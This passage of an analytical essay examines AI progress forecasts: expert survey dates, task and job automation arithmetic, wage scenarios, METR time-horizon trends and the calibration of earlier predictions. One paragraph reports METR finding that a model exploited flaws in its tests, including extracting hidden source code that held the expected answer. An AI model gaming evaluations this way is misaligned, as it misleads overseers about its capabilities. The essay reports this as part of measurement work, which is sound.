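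The index may also exaggerate the acceleration, because it covers tasks that are easy to check and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks miss how messy real research is. He cites internal OpenAI data on the length of research tasks that AI completes with 80% success. That length grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or extrapolated benchmark trends implied. This is weak evidence about Anthropic, which has published less detail. But messy work requires research taste, which the second stage of the AI Futures Model depends on, so slow progress on such work would be a strong reason to expect a longer takeoff.

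METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion, having changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation. Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the published version, along with most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. McCandlish defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. But the cuts also prevent outsiders from checking whether experiments and chips will soon slow the loop.

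## What do slow and fast curves imply for when work is automated?

On a slow capability path, AI can do parts of many jobs years before it can do most of those jobs completely. On a fast path, the same progression takes months, so workers get little warning. Neither path determines when people lose their jobs, because employers may take decades to use what AI can already do.

### Four dates

AI might be able to answer billing questions in one year and do everything else a call-centre agent does ten years later. Call centres might take another decade to install it, and some agents might keep their jobs even then. Forecasts often run these four dates together, but survey questions usually ask about one of them:

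| Date | Survey questions about it |
|---|---|
| AI can do a task | The ESPAI on 39 separate tasks and on HLMI, which covers all tasks; the 2018 conference survey on shares of tasks |
| AI can do every task in an occupation | The ESPAI on four occupations and on FAOL, which covers all occupations |
| Firms adopt AI | None of the ESPAI's milestone questions |
| Workers lose their jobs | The economists' survey, indirectly, through labour force participation |

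For the 39 tasks, Grace and colleagues told respondents to call a task feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year, whether or not the lab would choose to. Cost didn't matter, whereas HLMI and FAOL require machines to be cheaper than people. Respondents gave most of the tasks at least even odds of being feasible within ten years, but didn't give HLMI or FAOL even odds until much later.

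The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI falls between the second date and the third, because the system must be on sale but employers needn't have replaced staff with it. Labour force participation is only a rough guide to the fourth date, since people who lose a job and look for another still count as participating.

The dates needn't come in this order. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) describes a shop that replaces four cashiers with four self-checkout kiosks and one employee to oversee them. Three jobs disappear even though the kiosks can't do everything a cashier does.

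### Why respondents date FAOL so late

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would seem to imply full automation of labor (FAOL), but in all three rounds of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), the 50% date for FAOL was more than sixty years later than the 50% date for HLMI. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why and list several possible causes.

Only the HLMI question rules out major disruption to science, but this difference can't explain much of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts by itself. The average HLMI curve is at roughly 30% in 2037 and 80% in 2116, while the FAOL curve is at 10% and 50%. To account for the gap, disruption would have to prevent about two-thirds of the expected automation by 2037 but less than 40% of it by 2116, so it would have to begin almost immediately and then partly wear off.

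Respondents may also have ignored the instruction to think about feasibility and instead dated the adoption of AI in the workplace. But adding a fixed 30 years for adoption would have moved every point on the curve by the same amount, whereas the 10% date is ten years later for FAOL and the 50% date is 69 years later. Measured from the survey, both waits are between three and a half and four times as long.

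The order of the questions is a more convincing explanation. Before they reached FAOL, respondents estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last. The most popular category was computing and mathematics, their own broad field, with 91 answers. So they came to the FAOL question with a job in mind that they thought especially hard to automate. People asked about HLMI had no such prompt, and many may have pictured a typical task instead of the hardest one. Some respondents may also have included physical work when thinking about occupations but not about tasks.

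The hardest tasks matter because a job isn't fully automatable until AI can do all of it. Suppose an occupation consists of 20 tasks and each has the same chance of being automatable by a certain date. If the tasks are independent, the chance that AI can do all of them is the single-task chance raised to the power of 20:

| Chance for each task | Chance for all 20 |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 1 in a million |
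| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Independence means that learning whether AI can do one of the tasks gives no information about the others. This is unrealistic because the same improvement in AI often helps with many tasks. If the 20 tasks always became automatable together, a 95% chance for each would mean a 95% chance for the whole job. The true chance is probably between 36% and 95%.

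The effect on dates can be large. If each task has a median wait of ten years, and the chance that AI still can't do it halves every decade, then

chance that AI can do all 20 tasks within t years = (1 − 2^(−t/10))²⁰

This reaches 50% after about 49 years. The last few tasks in a job could delay its full automation by decades, even if AI could soon do most of the work. But HLMI also requires AI to do those last tasks, so this delay doesn't justify a later date for FAOL. It can explain the gap only if people overlook the hardest tasks until somebody asks them about actual jobs.

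### Long adjustment or little warning

The same arithmetic can be applied to the earlier slow and fast paths, on which AI's share of tasks rises from 10% to 90% in 20 years and in two. If every job consists of 20 tasks drawn at random from the economy, whole jobs become automatable much later than tasks do:

| | Slow path | Fast path |
|---|---|---|
| From half of tasks to half of whole jobs | 15 years | 18 months |
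| From 12% of whole jobs to 82% | 11 years | 13 months |

On the slow path, a typical worker spends more than a decade alongside AI that can do most but not all of their job. Some workers can concentrate on the remaining tasks, and students can choose different careers. On the fast path, this period is shorter than most degree courses. Many occupations then become fully automatable within about a year of one another, so switching occupations may offer little protection.

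Christiano argues that a slow takeoff can mean AI matters sooner, because weaker AI is already valuable and has large economic effects before the most advanced systems exist. For example, if a slow and a fast path both automate 90% of tasks by 2050, the slow one might pass 10% in 2030 and the fast one only in 2048. If both paths instead pass 10% in 2030, the fast one has larger effects sooner, since it reaches 90% by 2032. Christiano's argument compares paths that reach very advanced AI on the same date, so it doesn't imply that slower progress from today would bring larger effects.

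Economists disagree about how valuable partial automation would be. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects estimates of AI's effect on annual growth that range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. The highest comes from GATE, a model by the research group Epoch AI, in which the world economy already grows by 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks. GATE's lead author, Ege Erdil, doesn't expect 30% growth in the United States over the next ten years.

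Daron Acemoglu gives the low figure. He starts from an estimate that AI could affect 20% of US work tasks, then assumes that firms could profitably automate only 23% of those within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks (0.20 × 0.23). With average labour savings of 27% on those tasks, he expects total productivity to rise by no more than 0.71% over the decade.

If Acemoglu is right, AI could improve gradually without the early economic effects that Christiano expects. A reply to *Heretical thoughts on AI* argues that weak economic effects count against a slow takeoff with economic consequences but not against one without them.

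### Wages if all work is automated in 20 years or five

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model what automation would do to output and wages. They divide work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises steadily. The scenarios differ in how many tasks lie at each level:

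| Scenario | Pace of automation | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Grows by about 2% a year | Keep rising |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Growth eventually reaches 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Growth takes off sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |

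Wages collapse before the last task is automated because of what happens to labour's scarcity. At first, production depends on people for the tasks that machines can't do. As those tasks become fewer, more workers compete to do them. Beyond a certain point there are too many workers for the remaining human tasks, so some have to do work that machines can also do, and a worker's wage falls to what a unit of capital earns. With K units of capital and L of labour, this happens when

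share of tasks automated ≥ K / (K + L)

Korinek and Suh start with 4.6 units of capital, one unit of labour and about 61% of tasks already automated. If capital stayed fixed, wages would reach their floor when 82% of tasks were automated, after roughly 11 years in the 20-year scenario and 2.7 years in the five-year one. Investment adds capital and delays that point. Fast automation leaves much less time for this, which is why they describe the outcome as a race between automation and capital accumulation. With their starting values, the wage falls from about 1.4 to 0.5, a drop of 64%.

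A fourth scenario combines a burst of automation with a long tail of tasks that remain hard to automate. Wages collapse much as in the five-year scenario, but start to recover around the ninth year because capital has caught up and labour is scarce again. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) points out in a summary of the scenarios that wages may therefore fall even if full automation never happens.

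None of these figures is a forecast. The 5 and 20 years come from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who said in May 2023 that AGI might be that far away. The long-run growth rate follows from four assumptions:

growth = (productivity − impatience − depreciation) / risk aversion = (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.10) / 2 = 18%

If productivity were 0.4 instead of 0.5, growth would be 13%. At 18%, output doubles about every four years, so even an economy that automated all its work within five years wouldn't settle into the one-year doublings of Christiano's test.

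The model also leaves out the third date, because in it firms use machines for a task as soon as that is profitable. Everyone who loses work finds other work at the going wage, so displacement appears as lower pay instead of unemployment. A single representative household owns all the capital and supplies all the labour, whereas a real worker without savings would earn lower wages and receive none of the growing returns to capital.

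Korinek and Suh change some other assumptions themselves. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages peak after about 10 years and labour stops being scarce after 25, even in the business-as-usual scenario. But wages can keep growing if society reserves enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges.

### Testing language models on ordinary work

Models of this kind assume a pace of automation, but researchers can also measure how well AI does people's work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) did this using O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and their tasks, to test whether AI progress resembles a crashing wave, which quickly makes a narrow group of tasks automatable, or a rising tide, which gradually improves performance on nearly all of them.

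The team used GPT-4 to pick out the tasks in the catalogue, about 63% of them, on which a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time. GPT-5 then wrote short, realistic examples of each task. The team gave the examples to 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025, and recruited Americans with at least six months' experience in the relevant occupation to rate the answers. Each rater saw five answers to the same example without being told that AI had written them. The results cover 6,648 tasks, 12,078 examples and 60,845 ratings.

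Raters scored each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see it. A score of 7 meant that the answer was minimally sufficient without any edits, 8 that it matched an average worker and 9 that it was better. The study counts scores of 7 or more as success and fits the equation

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β × log₁₀(task length)

where p is the chance of success and task length is how long a person would need. This gives yet another kind of curve, since it plots success against the length of the task instead of against time. A steep curve means that models succeed at nearly all short tasks and fail at nearly all long ones. As AI improves, tasks of a particular length then go quickly from failure to success, which is the crashing wave.

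The curve is quite flat, with a slope (β) of −0.27. Making a task ten times as long lowers the average success rate of 60% by less than seven percentage points. METR's research and software tasks give a slope of −1.08, four times as steep. If a model succeeds at half of all one-hour tasks, it would succeed at about 43% of ten-hour tasks on the flatter curve and 25% on the steeper one. Mertens and colleagues suspect that the type of task explains the difference, because METR's tasks usually have a definite right answer.

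Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks of about 1.5 hours rose from 60% to more than 70%. The study extends this trend to 2030:

| Quality of the answer | Average of all 41 models | Best models in 2030, projected |
|---|---|---|
| At least minimally sufficient | 60% | 88% to 97% |
| At least as good as an average worker's | 50% | 85% to 96% |
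| Better than an average worker's | 27% | 78% to 91% |

The ranges mainly reflect differences between short and long tasks, so they aren't uncertainty intervals for the date or the success rate. An early version from March 2026, with about 17,000 ratings, projected success rates of 80% to 95% by 2029, counting minimally sufficient answers as successes.

That version also shows why a flat curve makes some measures of speed misleading. Mertens and colleagues first estimated that the length of task at which models reach a given success rate doubles every 3.8 months. With more data, the figure fell to 2.7 months, although the estimated yearly rise in success rates barely changed, from 8–11 percentage points to 7.9–10. On a flat curve, a small rise in the success rate corresponds to a large increase in task length. The team therefore prefers to measure progress by success rates.

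Even the projected rates for 2030 wouldn't amount to full automation of most jobs. If failures were independent, a model with an 88% success rate on each task would have an 8% chance of completing 20 tasks without a failure. At 97%, the chance would be 54%. An employer could still save a lot of labour by having one person check the work of several AI systems.

The sample also favours language models. Every example contained all the information needed to complete it, and models had to answer in no more than 700 words, so the study leaves out work that involves opening files, using software or going back and forth with colleagues. It also excludes purely physical work. Success rates ranged from 50% for legal work to 69% for installation, maintenance and repair, but the latter figure covers only the parts of those jobs that can be done in writing. Raters judged how good an answer looked, without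 testing whether it worked in practice.

Mertens and colleagues call their projection an upper bound, since growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms may slow down. That description is too confident, because the newest model in the study dates from August 2025, before the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic.

Results on other tests vary more widely. In GDPval, OpenAI's set of professional tasks that take people seven hours on average, expert judges rated the work of GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, as equal to or better than a professional's 83% of the time, according to Tawil. That same month, the best system on the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects that take several days, matched the human standard on only 4.17% of them. The gap suggests that AI systems can do well on separate professional tasks and still be far from able to complete a large project.

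### How quickly employers adopt AI

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy slowly even if its capabilities improve quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan summarises the outlook for labour as "Everything will change yet mostly stay the same" and expects the transformation to take decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor separate invention from the slower steps that follow it. In an example from Jotwell, a legal review site, building a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research product is innovation, and getting law firms to use that product widely is diffusion. *Lab vs. Life* explains that diffusion can require firms to change their processes and structures, and governments to change laws. Narayanan and Kapoor also think AI developers need feedback from real use to make further progress, so slow adoption would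 slow capability growth as well. The acceleration at Anthropic is some evidence against this last claim, since an AI company can try out its models on its own research without waiting for the rest of the economy.

Unreliability is another obstacle to automation. If a model is right 99% of the time but nobody knows which 1% is wrong, a person may still have to check everything. Tawil reports Narayanan and Kapoor's finding that nearly two years of rapid progress in capabilities brought only modest gains in reliability.

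Radiology shows that more capable AI does not always displace workers. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them. The Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, but it has 55% more radiologists than in 2016, according to the magazine Prospect. Hinton has since withdrawn the prediction. AI that does part of a job can make each worker more productive without reducing the number of workers, if there is enough demand for their work.

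Critics reply that the past may be a poor guide. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. An AI system that could work like a remote employee would fit into the email, documents and video calls that firms already use, whereas electric motors required new factories. Tawil adds that such systems could work around the clock, and that firms have a strong incentive to replace some of the work of top professionals, such as lawyers who charge more than $1,000 an hour. Established firms that adopt AI slowly could also lose business to new ones built around it.

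This reply is strongest for work done entirely on a computer, where mistakes do little harm and are easy to spot. It is much weaker for hospitals or aviation, where regulators and managers have good reasons to wait for evidence of reliability. Adoption could therefore be fast in some occupations and slow in others, even if AI became capable of both at the same time.

Employment data so far show an effect only on young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. A Stanford study from November 2025, which Tawil cites, found that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in these occupations had fallen by 16% relative to others. It found no change for older workers or in less exposed occupations. In an August 2026 update, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put the gap for young workers at 19% but found no widespread displacement.

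Other researchers dispute how much of the decline AI has caused. If AI is responsible, the pattern is what partial automation would produce. Firms can hire fewer juniors as soon as AI does the simpler parts of their work, long before it can do anyone's whole job.

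## How far can a forecast curve be extrapolated?

A forecast curve is well supported only within the range of its data, whether those are survey answers about AI arrival dates or measurements of what AI can do. Beyond that range, its path depends on the shape analysts chose, and the choice matters more the further they extend the curve.

### Beyond the last survey answer

In the 2023 ESPAI, the fixed-years group estimated the chance of full automation of labour (FAOL) within 10, 20 and 50 years. The median answers were 0%, 2% and 10%. Suppose one respondent gave exactly those answers. Four standard families of curve can pass through her 2% and 10%, and all four give a chance of about 0.5% for the first ten years, so her answers offer almost no basis for choosing between them. But they lead to very different dates:

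| Family of curve | 50% chance by | 80% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 2165 | 2250 | 2300 |
| Gamma | 2182 | 2308 | 2394 |
| Log-logistic | 2187 | 2370 | 2561 |
| Lognormal | 2252 | 2644 | 3070 |

The 90% dates differ by nearly eight centuries, although the last year she was asked about was 2073. All four families eventually rise towards 100%, so the fitted curve has an 80% date even if she thinks there is a 25% chance that FAOL will never happen, in which case her own probability can never exceed 75%.

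According to the raw answers that Adamczewski tabulates, at least 85% of the fixed-years group gave full automation of labor (FAOL) no more than a 60% chance within 50 years, so their 80% dates come from the fitted curve. Even the published median of 2116 is 43 years beyond the last year this group was asked about. The median for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), 2047, is much safer because it falls between two of the years they were asked about.

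Some very late dates do reflect what people believe. In the fixed-probabilities group, whose members named the years themselves, about 15% gave a year at least 500 years away for a 90% chance of FAOL. Changing the family of curve hardly changes the survey's average, which is less sensitive to that choice than one person's tail is. But every family Adamczewski tried still extrapolates the fixed-years answers past 2073.

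### How METR measures a time horizon

The most widely extrapolated trend in AI is METR's *time horizon*, which measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% horizon as the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed, or estimates the time when it has no reliable measurement.

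Each AI model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which can be much shorter than h. The figures in a March analysis by METR (2026) imply a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

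A 12-hour horizon means that a model succeeds at about half of the test tasks that take a professional 12 hours. It doesn't mean that the model works alone for 12 hours, a misreading that METR (2026) tried to correct in January. AI usually finishes such a task several times faster than a person. The horizon also doesn't show that the model can do half of an employee's 12-hour assignments. The professionals METR timed had little background on each task, like new hires, and the tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check.

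To find the trend, METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates and fits an exponential:

horizon = starting horizon × 2^(days / doubling time)

In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and estimated the doubling time again:

| Models included | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
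| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row barely reflects the new tasks, because METR reused its old results for the three earliest models. In the other two rows, the new tasks shorten the doubling time by about a fifth. METR thinks the new tasks probably cover a slightly different range of difficulty.

The choice of starting year matters even more. METR's confidence interval for the 131-day figure runs from 107 to 161 days, which excludes both 89 and 196. The interval includes how much the estimate would vary with a different set of tasks, but not uncertainty about which years best represent the future.

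### From 16 hours to a working year

If the horizon is 16 hours and keeps doubling at a steady rate, the wait for a longer one is

wait = doubling time × log₂(target / 16 hours)

A working month of 167 hours is about 3.4 doublings away, and a working year of 2,000 hours is about 7.0. METR's three doubling times give these waits:

| Target | 89 days | 131 days | 196 days | Gap between first and last |
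|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working month | 300 days | 443 days | 665 days | 1 year |
| Working year | 617 days | 911 days | 1,369 days | 2.1 years |
| Ten working years | 912 days | 1,346 days | 2,022 days | 3 years |

The slowest answer is always 2.2 times the fastest, so the gap in days grows with the distance. By contrast, if the true starting horizon is 8 hours instead of 16, every target is one doubling further away, which adds between 89 and 196 days whether the target horizon is a month or a decade. Over a long extrapolation, the doubling time therefore matters more than the starting horizon.

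### How reliable are the measurements?

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method. The old method penalised steep curves, which made every model's success rate appear to fall more gradually with task length than it really did. This inflated the 50% horizon for strong models, and the correction lowered recent values by up to 20%. A 20% drop is about a third of a doubling, or one to two months of progress at METR's estimated rates.

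The bigger problem is the small number of tasks. METR reported in its March analysis that confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in both directions, mainly because a different selection of tasks could give quite different results. Leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public would cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over seven. Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on those tasks, and METR suspects the model is simply good at the kind of work a few of them require.

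A model's fitted horizon can also fall when the model does better on easy tasks. If Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to nine. Occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve flatter, so it extends further into long tasks, where there is little data to constrain it.

These weaknesses are most serious near the top of the range. The January set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of them. No task was longer than 30 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks. A working month is ten times that limit and a working year is 125 times, so the calculation above extends the trend far beyond METR's measurements.

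Cheating also makes a model's time horizon harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in METR's tests more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored such attempts.

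The doubling time is less sensitive to many of these errors than the horizons are. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, whereas a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If every task takes humans half as long as METR estimates, every horizon halves, but the doubling time stays the same.

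An error that affects long tasks differently from short ones could still distort the trend. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR had timed more capable people on the harder tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that some doublings of the time horizon are harder than others. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely more difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. METR's trend since 2024 starts in that easier range, because GPT-4o, released that year, had a horizon of about five minutes. The 89-day doubling time may therefore partly reflect easier progress that AI has already made.

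### Later measurements

In November 2026, METR published results from a new set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of such tasks doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

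That is a doubling time of about 110 days, between METR's two faster estimates from January. At that rate, the time horizon would grow from 40 hours to a working month in 7.4 months and to a working year in about 20 months. The longer tasks extend the measured range, so these extrapolations go less far beyond it than those from 16 hours, but a working year is still 50 times as long as 40 hours.

The new results also show how much the trend depends on the type of task. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgment. In one, AI models designed new evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

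Results from ordinary research work point the same way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete real research tasks on their own:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If success falls with task length along a curve like METR's, the 50% horizon on these tasks rose from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours, doubling roughly every five months. At that rate, the agents would need another 21 months to reach a horizon of one working week, which the best models have apparently already reached on METR's tasks. The doubling time is a crude estimate from two bands of task length, and OpenAI's researchers may have given agents harder work as the year went on.

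The figures support Naam's argument that extrapolating METR's chart overstates what AI can do in real research, but they aren't evidence that progress on such work is slow in absolute terms. A forecaster can use METR's trend for well-specified software tasks, but needs separate evidence to apply the same dates to a whole research job.

### If each doubling is faster than the last

So far the doubling time has been constant. Suppose instead that the next doubling takes t months and each later one takes a fixed fraction r of the time before it. The earlier formula for doublings during takeoff applies here too, with r in place of b, so if r is below 1, all remaining doublings fit into t / (1 − r). With t at four months, the limit is 40 months when r is 0.9 and 80 months when r is 0.95. The table gives the wait in months from a 16-hour horizon, along with a case in which doublings get slower:

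| Target | r = 0.9 | r = 0.95 | r = 1 | r = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 doublings (about 1 working year) | 21 | 24 | 28 | 38 |
| 14 doublings (about 130 working years) | 31 | 41 | 56 | 112 |
| 28 doublings (about 2 million working years) | 38 | 61 | 112 | 537 |
| Any length at all | 40 | 80 | never | never |

For a horizon of one working year, the first three columns differ by only seven months. At longer horizons, r matters most. Raising the target from 130 working years to 2 million adds more than four and a half years if r is 1, but only seven months if r is 0.9. With r at 0.9, a forecaster therefore hardly needs to decide how long a horizon a milestone requires.

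The argument for a value below 1 is that AI might eventually outperform people on tasks of every length. Its horizon would then be infinite, which steady doubling can never reach. But this argument doesn't establish when the doublings would start to speed up. METR compared several curves on models released up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date.

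METR's shorter doubling times for recent years could reflect continuing acceleration or a single change of pace around 2024. According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed, has driven gains in coding and mathematics. If AI companies achieved the faster pace by devoting a rising share of their computing power to reinforcement learning, they can't sustain it that way forever. The 3.6-month figure from November is also no shorter than the 89 days in January, although the two are based on different tasks.

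The choice of which models to include can also change the apparent trend. thezvi notes that, looking only at Anthropic's public models, one could see a single sudden jump at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. He thinks the unreleased models that METR examined rule this out. Including the most recent of them raised the estimated acceleration on Anthropic's capability index from about 1.7 times the earlier rate to 1.9 times.

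A few doublings are too little data to determine r. If the first takes 120 days, four doublings take 480 days when r is 1 and 413 when it is 0.9. That 67-day difference is little more than half a doubling, while each measured horizon could be wrong by a whole doubling in either direction. A future slowdown is equally hard to detect in advance. METR doesn't fit an S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign of slowing, and because the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

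The blogger titotal made a related criticism of the *AI 2027* timelines model in June 2025. One version of that model assumed that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last, so r was 0.9. titotal objected that this assumption makes the horizon become infinite at a finite date, that there is little evidence for a curve of this shape, and that the starting horizon has almost no effect on the forecast. For example, if a milestone is ten doublings away and the first takes four months, the wait is 26 months. Starting with a horizon a thousand times shorter adds about ten doublings but only nine months. If every doubling took four months, it would add 40 months.

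Lifland, replying for the modeling team, accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model, but defended faster-than-exponential growth as plausible. Sarma and colleagues recommend this kind of outside scrutiny for influential forecasting models, along with systematic comparisons of the models' predictions with actual outcomes.

### A model without time horizons

The assumption still has a large effect in the newer AI Futures Model. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Thomas Kwa reports that one parameter, which sets whether successive doublings get easier or harder, can move the automated coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049. He doubts that anyone can estimate this parameter precisely, because the time horizon is too poorly defined.

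Kwa's alternative, from February 2026, has eight parameters instead of 33 and doesn't use time horizons. It links the share of AI research that AI can automate, f, directly to effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of software:

f = 1 / (1 + (E / effective compute)^v)

E is the effective compute at which AI can automate half the work, and v determines how quickly the automated share, f, rises as effective compute grows. Automation speeds up research by a factor of 1 / (1 − f), and faster research improves the software. Kwa assumed that AI had automated between 25% and 50% of the work in January 2026 and that software was becoming five times as efficient each year.

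Across his range for v, going from 50% to 99% automation takes between about 1,000 and 240 million times as much effective compute. Computing power in the model initially grows 2.6-fold a year, so effective compute grows about 13-fold a year. If that pace held, the smaller increase would take less than three years and the larger one only seven and a half.

The note gives the median date for 99% automation as late 2032 in its introduction and mid-2032 in a later passage. Slow automation and steeply diminishing returns to software research delay that date most, but neither alone pushes the median past 2036. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it.

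That conclusion is stronger than Kwa's model can support. He spent about 15 hours on the model and describes its parameters as basically educated guesses. Each parameter has fixed upper and lower limits, so the simulations don't cover the possibility that its true value lies outside them. Kwa also says he probably can't test the model on earlier years, because AI automated so little research before 2025. The model's agreement with the AI Futures Model is only modest support for either, since he took the basic design from that model and used similar assumptions about computing power.

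The simpler model does have two advantages. It forecasts a date in the early 2030s without assuming that time horizons grow faster than exponentially. Researchers could also measure its most important inputs, such as how much AI speeds up real projects and how quickly that speed-up grows.

### Reading a forecast chart

Five checks are enough to find out how much of a forecast chart rests on evidence:

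1. Read the vertical axis. If it shows probability, a steep line means confidence about a date. If it shows capability, a steep line means fast progress. Check for a logarithmic scale too, because exponential growth looks like a straight line on one.
2. Find the exact milestone, including the success rate and the kind of task. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was ten times as long at 50% success as at 80%.
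3. Identify what the shaded band covers. It may show a forecaster's own uncertainty, disagreement between people or sampling error, and it rarely allows for a wrong choice of curve.
4. Mark the first and last points where somebody gave an answer or took a measurement. Anything outside them is extrapolation, even if the line continues without a break.
5. Find out what shape the analysts assumed, then try another that fits the same points. If the date moves by a few months, the shape hardly matters. If it moves by decades, the date mostly reflects the assumption.

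## How have earlier forecasts and their intervals held up?

AI researchers who answered a 2016 survey predicted almost exactly how many near-term milestones AI would reach by 2023. Forecasts from 2025 and 2026 have been less accurate so far, and most predicted slower progress than has occurred. Neither result shows directly whether the intervals for HLMI or AGI are the right width.

### What calibration means

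Forecasters are *calibrated* if the events they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. Likewise, the range from a forecast's 10th to its 90th percentile should contain the outcome in about 80% of cases. Intervals that contain the outcome only half the time are too narrow, and intervals that almost always contain it are too wide.

Checking whether a forecaster's intervals are calibrated takes many forecasts. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives ten 80% intervals has about a one-in-eight chance of missing with four or more, so a single AGI date can't show much. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that respondents to the 2016 ESPAI gave HLMI a 10% chance within nine years and a 50% chance within 45. The nine years ended in 2025 without HLMI, but that was the likely result whether the true chance was 1%, 10% or 30%.

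A good interval is not only calibrated but also as narrow as the evidence allows. A forecast that AGI will arrive between tomorrow and the year 3000 will probably be right, but it is useless for planning.

Researchers test forecasters on near-term milestones because there are more of them and they resolve sooner. This method assumes that people who can predict progress in areas like speech recognition can also predict HLMI. Levermore (2023), who scored the 2016 survey, found no evidence either way on whether good short-term forecasters are also good long-term forecasters.

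### The 2016 milestones

The 2016 survey asked about 32 narrow tasks, from folding laundry to writing Python code. Levermore used the median answers of the fixed-probabilities group because none of the periods in the fixed-years questions had ended. Under the survey's definition, a task counts as feasible up to a year before a lab gets AI to do it, so he compared the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey with what AI had publicly achieved a year after that, by February 2023.

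| Median forecast | Tasks | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10% to 49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50% to 89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

The forecasts implied about nine successes, and Levermore counted ten, with a 90% interval of 7 to 15 for the true number. He also calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = Σ (p − o)² / n

Here p is the forecast probability of an event, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and n is the number of forecasts. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. The survey's score was 0.21.

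To find out whether the respondents had been too optimistic or too cautious, Levermore moved all their dates and scored them again. He rounded most forecasts down to 10%, 50% or 90%, which is crude. The last column instead draws straight lines between the published dates:

| Forecasts | Levermore's score | Score with straight lines |
|---|---|---|
| All waits 1.5 times as long | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| As given | 0.21 | 0.22 |
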